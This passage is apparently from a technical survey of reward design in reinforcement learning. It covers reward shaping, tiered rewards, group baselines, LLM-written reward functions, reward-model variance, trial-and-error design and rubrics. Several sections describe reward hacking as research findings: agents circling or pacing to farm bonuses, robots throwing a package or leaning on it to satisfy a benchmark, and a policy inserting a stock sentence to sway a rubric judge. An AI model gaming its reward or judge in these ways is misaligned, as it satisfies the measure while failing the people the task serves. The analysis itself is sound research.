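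Random wandering in a plain corridor isn't exponentially slow, but the value of the goal moves back only one square per rollout. In a corridor of sixty squares, an agent that follows its estimates where they differ and picks a direction at random elsewhere therefore takes about 72,000 random steps before the estimate at the first square changes.

Reaching the goal can take exponential time when a wrong move undoes earlier progress. Suppose there are 21 squares, and a wrong move on any of them sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses between two actions at random then has to choose correctly twenty times in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average, while |A||S|² is only 882.

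### Subgoals and dense rewards

A designer who knows the route can also reward the agent along the way. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals in the long corridor, one on every third square, and kept the penalty of −1 on ordinary squares and the reward of 1 at the goal. They then looked for a single reward to use at every subgoal.

A positive subgoal reward fails because an agent can collect it every second step by stepping on and off the same subgoal, but only every third step by walking forward. With a discount of 0.95, the goal is too distant to make up for this difference unless the subgoal reward is below about −0.67. The researchers used −0.7, which is only slightly better than the reward for an ordinary square.

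This constant subgoal reward was correct, but the agent learned more slowly from it than from the reward with no subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. The increasing rewards had a subjective discount of 0.82, compared with about 0.95 for the constant reward, which had no slack. Increasing the rewards makes the next subgoal worth more than the last one, so the agent gains less from staying where it is.

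The linear program could also set a different reward on every square. The resulting reward had a subjective discount of 0.21 and was negative on every square before the goal, so that none could compete with the goal. The agent learned much more slowly from another fully dense reward that had the same best policy but an action gap close to zero. Dense rewards help if they make the right action stand out, but a poor set can be worse than a simple penalty and a goal reward.

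Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, offer a rule that doesn't require a model of the environment. The designer sorts states into tiers from worst to best. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), the rewards must satisfy

r_obstacle < r_ordinary / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The agent should prefer reaching the goal to wandering among ordinary states forever, and prefer wandering to hitting an obstacle such as lava. With γ = 0.9, the textbook rewards meet this condition because the return is −1 for hitting an obstacle, −0.4 for wandering forever and 1 for reaching the goal. If the reward in each ordinary state were −0.2 instead of −0.04, the return from wandering would be −2, and the agent might walk into the lava to end its losses.

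Ranking the rewards in the right order is not enough. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,000 random rewards for the lava grid in which lava was worst and the goal best, and 90.5% led to a policy that another policy dominated. One policy dominates another if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and is strictly better at some point. The rule guarantees a policy that no other policy dominates, but it doesn't determine how much risk the agent should take to arrive sooner, so two rewards that both obey it can produce agents that take different amounts of risk.

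With more tiers, the best tier gets 0 and each lower tier gets the reward of the tier above divided by 1 − γ, minus a small constant. If γ is 0.9 and the constant is 0.1, six tiers get 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1, −111.1 and −1,111.1. These would suit a grid in which the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Q-learning learned this task faster with Zhou and colleagues' tiered reward than with a step penalty. The tiered reward also did better in three small navigation tasks with images and PPO, though results in one varied a lot between runs.

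The exponential growth is a problem for neural networks, which need rewards in a limited range. Rescaling the rewards to between −1 and 0 left the upper tiers in one task differing by as little as 10⁻¹⁵, and using more than five tiers slowed learning.

### Adding a reward that cancels out

Reward shaping adds rewards to the original one to speed up learning. It can go wrong, as it did in the corridor, where a bonus for steps to the right made pacing between squares 1 and 2 worth more than reaching the goal.

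In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward for the half that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

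Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express a guess about how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a rollout that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these additions is

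[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. (If attempts never end, the first term shrinks to nothing, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials have a limit.) The route therefore makes no difference to the total. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. The same argument applies from any later state, which gives

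Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Policies that are optimal or nearly optimal under the shaped reward remain so under the original reward.

For the five-square corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the potentials of squares 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the goal's is 0. The rewards are then:

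| Move | Original reward | With a bonus of 1 for each step right | With the potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 to goal | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Return, straight to the goal | 0.729 | 4.17 | 0.729 |
| Return, pacing between 1 and 2 forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

Pacing earns nothing with the potential, because the 0.9 for stepping forward cancels the −1 for stepping back, which is discounted to −0.9. The returns match the original ones because the starting square has a potential of 0.

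In the last step, entering the goal now earns −2 because the agent loses the 3 points of potential it gained on the way. Subtracting this potential at some end states but not others can change the best policy. For example, a pit beside square 4 might also end the attempt but keep a potential of 3 because it is so close to the goal. Falling into it would earn 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, which is better than the −2 for entering the goal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the usual remedy is to set the potential of every end state to 0, and that a designer who lets a network learn the potential has to impose this explicitly.

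Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition that doesn't have this form may change the best policy. Many useful additions don't have it, including the exploration bonuses that helped agents on Montezuma's Revenge. Bahrpeyma describes several recent corrections for such bonuses, including one that subtracts every bonus again before the episode ends. On Montezuma's Revenge, earlier corrections of this kind did no better than exploring without a bonus, but a newer one that uses the agent's value estimates kept the bonus's benefit.

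### A potential is only as good as the guess behind it

The theorem guarantees that shaping is safe, but not that it is useful. A potential of 0 everywhere satisfies it and does nothing.

The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. With the corridor's values (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1) as potentials, every step to the right, including the one into the goal, earns 0 in total, and every step to the left earns a negative reward. The agent could choose correctly by looking only at the next reward, so the subjective discount is zero.

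In practice, the designer has to estimate them. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an estimate for a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time. The agent moves about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step, so a state ten squares away gets a potential of −10/0.8 = −12.5.

A potential based on straight-line distance would leave the best policy unchanged, but where there are walls, the agent might spend a long time in a dead end close to the goal before it learned to go around. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, points out that many systems for simulated robots reward a low-level agent for getting closer to a subgoal in a straight line, even though a straight path rarely exists. Zhang's alternative records which states the agent has moved between and bases the reward partly on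 those connections. It improved two existing methods in simulated mazes, but training took about twice as long.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains exactly what a potential does to Q-learning. Take one learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0, and another that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in s. When each first takes a step from s to s′ with reward r, the corrections (before multiplying by α) are

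with shaping: r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ × 0 − 0

with starting values: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The two learners' corrections are equal, so the second learner's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) above the first's. This makes the next corrections equal too, and the pattern continues throughout training. Since the difference is the same for every action in a state, the two learners behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing estimates.

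If the environment is small enough for a table of estimates, the designer can leave the reward alone and put knowledge about how to succeed into the initial estimates, as Sutton and Barto advise. Setting those estimates directly is harder with a neural network or a continuous range of states, and Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be worthwhile there.

The equivalence also explains why step penalties work. In the corridor, start with a goal reward of 9 and give squares 1 to 4 a potential of 10. An ordinary step then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the step into the goal earns 9 − 10 = −1, so every step has a penalty of −1. For Q-learning, this penalty is therefore the same as a goal reward of 9 with every estimate starting at 10, which is more than the agent can earn. Trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent then tries the others. In a second paper, *The Effect of Representation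 and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons proved that either a step penalty or a change in the starting values is enough to avoid exponential learning times.

Shaping can also slow learning. Zhou and colleagues used their tiers as a potential in the flag task and added it to a step penalty. With estimates that started at 0, the agent took orders of magnitude longer to learn than with the penalty alone. In the example with six tiers, the agent begins in the lowest, where Φ is −1,111.1. Every step that stays in this tier earns an extra (0.9 − 1) × (−1,111.1), or about 111 points. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but the agent's first few actions all look excellent, so it has little reason to try others. In Wiewiora's terms, this amounts to starting with extremely pessimistic estimates for everything the agent hasn't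 tried. When Zhou and colleagues raised all the starting estimates to 100,000, shaping no longer caused this delay, though the agent still learned faster with the tiered reward.

Another way to correct the problem is to add a constant c to the potential of every state except the end states. This changes the reward for each ordinary step by −(1 − γ)c, so a large enough c turns the extra 111 points into a penalty. In theory the shift only adds another constant to the return, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that it can make shaping more effective, and that how well it works depends on the initial estimates and the size of the original rewards.

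### Why a group baseline cancels it

Potential-based shaping has no effect under the usual method of training language models. It would otherwise be attractive when a model's attempts at a hard problem all fail, because the designer could add points for apparent progress without changing which answers are best.

Language model training typically uses no discount and gives each answer a single total. With γ = 1 and a potential of 0 at the end, the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), and s₀ is the prompt. All answers in a group share the same prompt, so they all get the same constant. The group mean falls by that constant and the standard deviation doesn't change:

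[(r − Φ(s₀)) − (mean − Φ(s₀))] / (standard deviation) = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

If four answers fail and the prompt has a potential of 0.4, each answer's reward changes from 0 to −0.4, and every advantage is still zero.

Shaping doesn't help REINFORCE much even when REINFORCE credits each action only with the return from that step onward. The shaped return from step t is the original return minus Φ(s_t), which is equivalent to using Φ(s_t) as a baseline, so the average update stays the same. Shaping can help more when an algorithm learns value estimates and uses them to evaluate single steps, because it affects those estimates early in training.

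The designer could stop subtracting the potential at the end. Each answer's reward would then include the potential of the state where it stopped, and a group of failures would no longer have identical rewards. This is ordinary partial credit, though, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the goal stays the same. A method that reliably earns 0.5 for a half-finished solution would score higher than one that solves the problem 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. When every answer in a group fails, an extra reward can produce an update only by favouring some failures over others, so the designer has to judge whether the favoured ones are closer to success.

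### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write such rewards as code, and a program can train an agent on each candidate to see which works. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The language model Kimi K2 wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds, and after each round it received the rankings of the earlier ones. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with each candidate for 500 steps of GRPO with a group size of four.

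They always added the candidate to three fixed rewards, two for format and one for the answer. An exactly correct answer earned 3, a wrong one −1.5, and an answer within 10% or 20% of the right one earned partial credit. Accuracy was 43.8% with the fixed rewards alone, 64.9% with the best candidate added, and 66.0% with the best combination of five.

The best candidate counts the lines of reasoning without checking the answer. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one and −1 for none. An agent could exploit this by adding meaningless lines, so the researchers examined the model's output. The model wrote about six lines on average, twice as many as it needed for the full reward. Correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic in them. This makes simple padding unlikely, though it doesn't rule out subtler tricks.

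Three of the fifty candidates ruined the model:

| What the candidate rewarded | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer reasoning | 3.0% |
| 1 point if the correct answer did not appear in the reasoning, −1 if it did | 5.5% |
| 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 9.4% |

The last of these differs from the best candidate mainly in whether the behaviour it encourages is useful. Both rewards range from −1 to 3, a spread of 4 points, while a right answer scores 4.5 points more than a wrong one. A wrong answer with the full bonus therefore still scores less than an exactly correct answer without it. But the agent is trained to maximize its average reward, and shortening its reasoning to fit the limit gains 4 points for certain. This raises the average unless it lowers the chance of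 a correct answer by more than 4/4.5, or 89 percentage points. Writing several lines gains just as much, but it seems to help the model solve the problem.

The other two failures are harder to explain. Ahmadi and colleagues blame strong penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct, and that dominate training before the model has found a better approach. But the first candidate rewarded only correct answers, and a model with 43.8% accuracy would have received a higher reward than the final model did. Training may have pushed the model towards very short reasoning faster than its accuracy could adjust. By the time it was solving 3% of the problems, about 89% of groups of four contained no correct answer, so there were few correct answers left to reverse the decline. The second candidate gave its highest score to correct answers that the reasoning hadn't mentioned, which may have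 reinforced guessing. The researchers trained on each candidate only once, so neither explanation is certain.

The successes also call for caution. The researchers ranked the candidates on the same test questions they used for the final results, which slightly favours the winners. Part of the gain may come from formatting. A combination of three candidates scored 58.5% under strict rules about where the answer had to appear and 67.7% when any readable answer counted, about the same as the best combination. The main evidence that the ranking matters is that five randomly chosen candidates led to an accuracy of only 2.4%, but those five happened to include the reward for very short reasoning. About 28% of random sets of five would include at least one of the three ruinous candidates, so a single draw is weak evidence of how a typical set would do.

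*Eureka* (2023) used a language model to write and revise rewards for simulated robots, guided by numerical results such as the success rate. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model videos of the trained agents. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write several candidate rewards. After training an agent on each candidate, RDA scores every subtask from the videos, describes what went wrong and revises the best candidate's rewards. It repeats this for five rounds.

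The researchers measured success with each benchmark's own test, and alignment by having GPT-4.1 rate how well videos matched the instruction. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the averages were:

| Reward | Success | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for success, 0 otherwise | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Dense reward written by people | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The two automatic methods did about equally well on these short tasks. On four longer tasks with a humanoid robot, RDA reached a success rate of 0.42 and an alignment score of 0.70, while Eureka had a slightly higher success rate but an alignment score of 0.47. When the instruction was to keep contact with a package while pushing it to a target, the robot trained with Eureka's reward learned to throw it, which the benchmark counted as a success because the package reached the target.

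RDA's early rewards for the same task had a similar flaw. The robot succeeded every time by leaning on the package with its torso, and its alignment score was 0.30. After analyzing the videos, the model changed the code so that the robot earned points for moving the package only while both hands touched it. The alignment score rose to 0.68 by the last round. In a test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, far more than any other change did.

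The comparison with people is less convincing than the comparison with Eureka. The researchers wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks after the benchmark's designers had written its rewards, so those rewards could not have been designed to reflect details such as using both hands. RDA also trained up to 40 agents per task to find a good reward. Its success rate in the two-task test fell from 1.0 to 0.20 when it tried one candidate reward per round instead of eight.

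RDA has trouble when the reward for one subtask works against the next. In the basketball task, the robot had to catch a ball and then throw it into the basket, but the reward for catching discouraged it from trying to throw. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the policy which subtask it is on, so it can learn to hold the ball during one subtask and let go during the next.

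## How the criteria trade off against one another

According to *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023), a reward function both guides the agent during training and defines what the trained agent is supposed to do. Clarity and alignment concern the definition, while learnability concerns the guidance.

The two jobs are compatible in principle. In the five-square corridor, a potential equal to the value of each square does both, but only a designer who has already solved the task can supply it. Most conflicts between the criteria come from a practical limit like this one, and they are unavoidable only if no one can remove the limit.

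### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that an accurate reward model can still be a very slow teacher. The speed of learning also depends on the reward variance:

Var(r) = E[(r(y) − mean)²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

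Here y and y′ are two independent answers by the current policy to the same prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends only on how far apart the scores are for answers the policy is likely to give.

Suppose a policy gives three answers equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks every pair correctly, but its variance is about 0.00007, compared with 0.17 for the true reward. The rest of its scale may be taken up by very good and very bad answers that this policy almost never gives. A pass/fail reward on a very hard problem is an extreme case. It is perfectly accurate, but its variance is p(1 − p), which is close to zero because the policy's probability of passing, p, is close to zero.

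Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. The constant depends on the network, the length of the answers and the KL penalty. In the example, V is 2,500 times smaller for the compressed scores, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is.

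They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. A model that ranks nearly every pair wrong can improve it quickly, provided it scores one good answer far above the rest. With 1,000 possible answers, that answer appears in only 0.2% of the pairs, so the second model's accuracy can be 0.2% or less.

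For the experiment, a strong reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human judgement, and its scores counted as the true reward. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven different rewards. Five came from reward models that had learned from ArmoRM's rankings, with varying amounts of data from Pythia's own answers. Another was ArmoRM's score, altered to separate the answers less while keeping their order. The last was the true reward itself. All seven were on the same scale:

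| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned, 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

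Training on the perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.111 raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and overall accuracy was 0.94.

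The negative correlation comes from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers deliberately made accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With a learned reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall because of reward hacking, as in the overoptimisation curves described earlier. In a separate test of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

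The training method also affects the result. The main experiment used RLOO, which compares each answer with the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so in the example with three answers it would compute the same advantages from the compressed scores as from the true rewards. It would also magnify any errors in those scores. If a developer only samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, variance is irrelevant, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

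A designer can avoid this conflict by spreading out the scores without changing their order, which raises the variance and keeps the accuracy at 100%. However, scores that rank the answers correctly can still misrank policies that choose among them at random. Suppose the designer stretches the three scores to 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer then averages 0.9, while one that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% averages 0.6, even though their true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. Always giving the best answer is still optimal, so the stretched scores do harm only if the agent can't learn to do that.

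### A different reward for a limited agent

Agents often can't learn the best policy, and then the designer's own reward may not be the best one to train them on. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out a framework for choosing the reward by its results. Let M be the designer's measure of success. The optimal reward is

r* = argmax over r of E[M(τ)]

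where τ is a trajectory of the policy that the agent learns when it trains on r. If M can itself serve as a reward, it is one of the candidates, so r* can't do worse than M. And if the agent would find the best policy for M anyway, r* can't do better. Any advantage must therefore come from the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, make this their main claim, and Qian and colleagues give the example of a policy network that can't represent the best behaviour.

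The corridor shows both the benefit and the danger. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, an agent that considers only the next reward moves at random until it reaches square 4, and it needs 13 steps on average to finish. With an extra point for every step to the right, it walks straight to the goal in four steps. But the same bonus keeps a far-sighted agent from ever finishing.

A reward chosen for a weak agent can become misaligned when the agent improves. Something similar happened in Pan and colleagues' motorway simulation, where small networks learned to merge and large ones learned to block the slip road.

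A standard test for this kind of reward search is a small grid called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 10% at each step. The designer's measure is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. An earlier search by Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best reward for one version of the task was:

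| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes a hungry agent less when it isn't thirsty, so unlike the designer's measure, it gives the agent a reason to drink before it has ever eaten.

### Experts who tune rewards by trial and error

In practice, people search for such rewards by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts how they had designed their most recent reward, and 92% said by trial and error. The researchers then used Hungry Thirsty to test whether a reward tuned this way suits only the algorithm it was tuned on.

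They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, each made of four numbers like those in the table above, and ranked the rewards by the designer's measure. Then they changed the discount or the learning rate and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. For 107 rewards tested with four algorithms, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

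One reward function gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Averaged over training, agents learning from it were free of hunger for about 47 of the 200 steps in an episode when the discount factor was 0.8, and about 6 when it was 0.99. The comparison is reliable because the researchers repeated it 1,000 times.

The rankings are noisier, since most rewards had only ten runs per setting. Another reward gave an average of 46 steps without hunger under a version of DQN and almost none under a policy-gradient method called A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. The difference was real but smaller, as expected after picking the most extreme case from a noisy list. Some of the disagreement between rankings is probably due to this noise. Learning speed doesn't explain all of the rest, because changing the discount can also change which policy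 is best under a given reward.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for the task. Each had an hour and could choose the algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the designer's measure directly, yet 97% of the participants added something to it. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had the right optimal policy, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

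One participant chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

This reward rates the four situations reasonably, but the best policy under it is to stay by the water forever, because a hungry agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 at nearly every step. Most participants (83%) thought about the reward as a rating of this sort, and only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time.

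Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. A reward they had discarded did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly better" meant only four more steps without hunger per episode, but some differences were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that gave about 28 such steps with the version of DQN tested and submitted one that gave 0.2.

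This affects research as well as products, because a comparison of algorithms favours the one used to tune the reward. The study covers a single toy task with a known measure of success, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But it suggests that a reward that speeds up learning for one algorithm may not help another, even if it specifies the goal correctly.

### Dense rewards and the tasks they leave out

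A dense reward can also improve performance on the task it measures at the expense of other tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning task. The model searches for flights, hotels and so on, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against common-sense rules, such as not inventing a hotel, and the user's requirements, such as a budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

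The researchers compared four rewards. The densest added up all the scores, including the share of checks passed. A semi-sparse reward gave credit only for passing all the common-sense checks, meeting all the user's requirements, or both. The sparsest gave credit only for complete success. The fourth began as the densest reward and switched during training to crediting only complete success.

They also tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search tool. The table gives the percentage of successful trips and the average percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters:

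| Reward | 1.5B trips | 1.5B questions | 3B trips | 3B questions | 7B trips | 7B questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 30.7 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
| Densest | 33.1 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 31.6 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 31.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Dense, then success only | 34.9 | 16.9 | 49.9 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

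The densest reward gave the largest model its best results on the travel task but its worst on question answering, where it scored 5.2 points lower than before training. Wu and colleagues call this drop an alignment tax and attribute it to overfitting to the format of the travel task.

Density can't fully explain the drop in the largest model's question score, because the success-only reward, the sparsest of the four, also lowered it, by 3.2 points. The reward that switched from dense to sparse was the best for both trips and questions in the 3-billion-parameter model, but in the smallest model it was the best for trips and by far the worst for questions. The smaller models answered more questions correctly after training with any of the four rewards, so the drop appears only at the largest size tested.

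Whether this counts as misalignment depends on the designer's goal. The densest reward was the best of the four if the goal was only a travel planner. If the goal was a generally capable assistant, all four rewards measured only a small part of it, and the densest one happened to do the most damage to the rest of that goal.

### Rewards that people can inspect

Clarity and learnability conflict when a reward needs many values to guide the agent. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues look for rewards that speed up learning but are non-zero in only a few states, so that a person can check them. They are partly motivated by uses that teach people, such as educational games and training simulators, where the learner has to understand what the points are for.

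They measure informativeness by how soon the right action starts to look right. For a state s and an action a, let δ_h(s, a) be the advantage of the best action over a when the agent counts only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps. Let δ*(s, a) be the full advantage under the original reward, with no limit on how far ahead the agent looks. The informativeness of a new reward is

I = − Σ max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

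summed over states, wrong actions and several values of h. The highest possible score is 0, which means that a short-sighted agent can already see the full advantage of acting correctly.

An algorithm then picks a few states, one at a time, and chooses rewards for them that make I as high as possible. It may only use rewards whose best policies are also best under the original reward. The test environment was a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 at a goal in the far corner. Devidze's later thesis gives the number of episodes that Q-learning needed to reach 95% of the best expected reward:

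| Reward | States with a non-zero reward | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | 20,570 |
| Written by hand, five subgoals | 6 | never |
| Optimised, same five subgoals | 6 | 14,252 |
| Optimised, three states chosen by the algorithm | 4 | 1,514 |
| Optimised, five states chosen by the algorithm | 6 | 822 |
| Optimised, no limit on states | 49 | 90 |
| Potential based on the true values | 49 | 15 |

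With rewards at only five well-chosen states, learning was 25 times as fast as with the original reward. Removing the limit on the number of states made it about nine times faster again. The conflict between sparseness and informativeness is unavoidable to the extent that allowing more states can never lower the best available score for informativeness, because the designer can always keep the sparse reward.

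Informativeness isn't a perfect guide to learning speed. The last two rewards in the table both have the highest possible score, but one needed six times as many episodes as the other. Informativeness also doesn't measure correctness. The handwritten reward gave 1 point for the right move at each subgoal and −1 for a wrong one, and it scored nearly as well as the optimised reward with the same subgoals. But the agent trained on it never learned the task. The agent could probably earn more by returning to a subgoal repeatedly. If every move succeeded, a point on every second step would be worth about 10.3 with the discount of 0.95, which is more than the goal is worth.

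Sparseness is also a questionable measure of how easy a reward is to understand. A penalty of −1 per step is non-zero in every state, so it is as dense as a reward can be by this measure, but it is easy to understand. Even a short list of rewards can have consequences that are hard to predict. The rewards in Booth and colleagues' study consisted of just four numbers, yet more than half of the participants submitted one with the wrong optimal policy in some layouts.

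Giving a reward a simple structure also keeps it readable. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide a similar grid into ten blocks and use the same rewards throughout each block, which reduces the number of values from 196 to 40. They make up for the coarser reward by adapting it to the agent during training. The program periodically checks what the agent does and raises the reward for actions that would improve on its current behavior.

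Agents learned considerably faster from these changing rewards than from fixed ones, especially when the researchers trained several agents with different bad habits. But anyone who wants to know what the agent was taught has to read a series of reward functions instead of one. The researchers also warn that changing the reward may make learning unstable.

Exploration bonuses are even harder to inspect. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that they often depend on the agent's entire training history and on additional neural networks. The same action can therefore earn different rewards at different times, and nobody can list the rewards in advance.

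### Exact checks and rubrics

The checks in TravelPlanner are narrow but exact. A program can add up the prices and compare the total with the budget, but it can't check whether anyone would enjoy the trip. A designer who cares about enjoyment can add a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a language model to score, such as "leaves enough time to rest". The reward then covers more of the goal but is less clear, because reasonable people can disagree about how much rest is enough.

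Exact checks can still give wrong results. In TravelPlanner, a language model converts the written itinerary into a standard format before the check, so a conversion error could make a good plan fail. Exact checks can also be unreliable when correct answers take many forms, as happens with rule-based checkers on general science questions.

A rubric adds some reward for a part of the goal that exact checks ignore. Suppose the language model accepts 80% of restful itineraries and 30% of exhausting ones. Making an itinerary restful then earns an extra 0.5 points on average. But if the policy discovers that a sentence about "plenty of time to relax" gets 95% of exhausting itineraries accepted, adding that sentence to an exhausting itinerary earns an extra 0.65 points on average, more than making the itinerary restful.

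Testing a reward model before training may not reveal this. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the learned reward model that was most accurate on other answers was the least accurate on answers from the model it would be used to train.

A designer can limit the damage by counting the rubric only when an itinerary passes all the exact checks. A persuasive plan that breaks the budget then gets no reward. But this makes the reward harder to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, the largest of Wu and colleagues' models passed all the checks on 19.7% of trips and the smallest on 6.9%, so about 80% and 93% of their itineraries would have received no rubric score.

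Clarity and alignment conflict whenever the goal includes something that no program can check. The designer then has to leave it out of the reward or rely on a judgement that may be wrong. Sometimes an exact rule can replace part of the judgement. In travel planning, for example, a rule could require "at least nine hours between the last activity of one day and the first of the next". But this rule is also a proxy, and a policy can satisfy it with a schedule that leaves the traveller exhausted by the evening.

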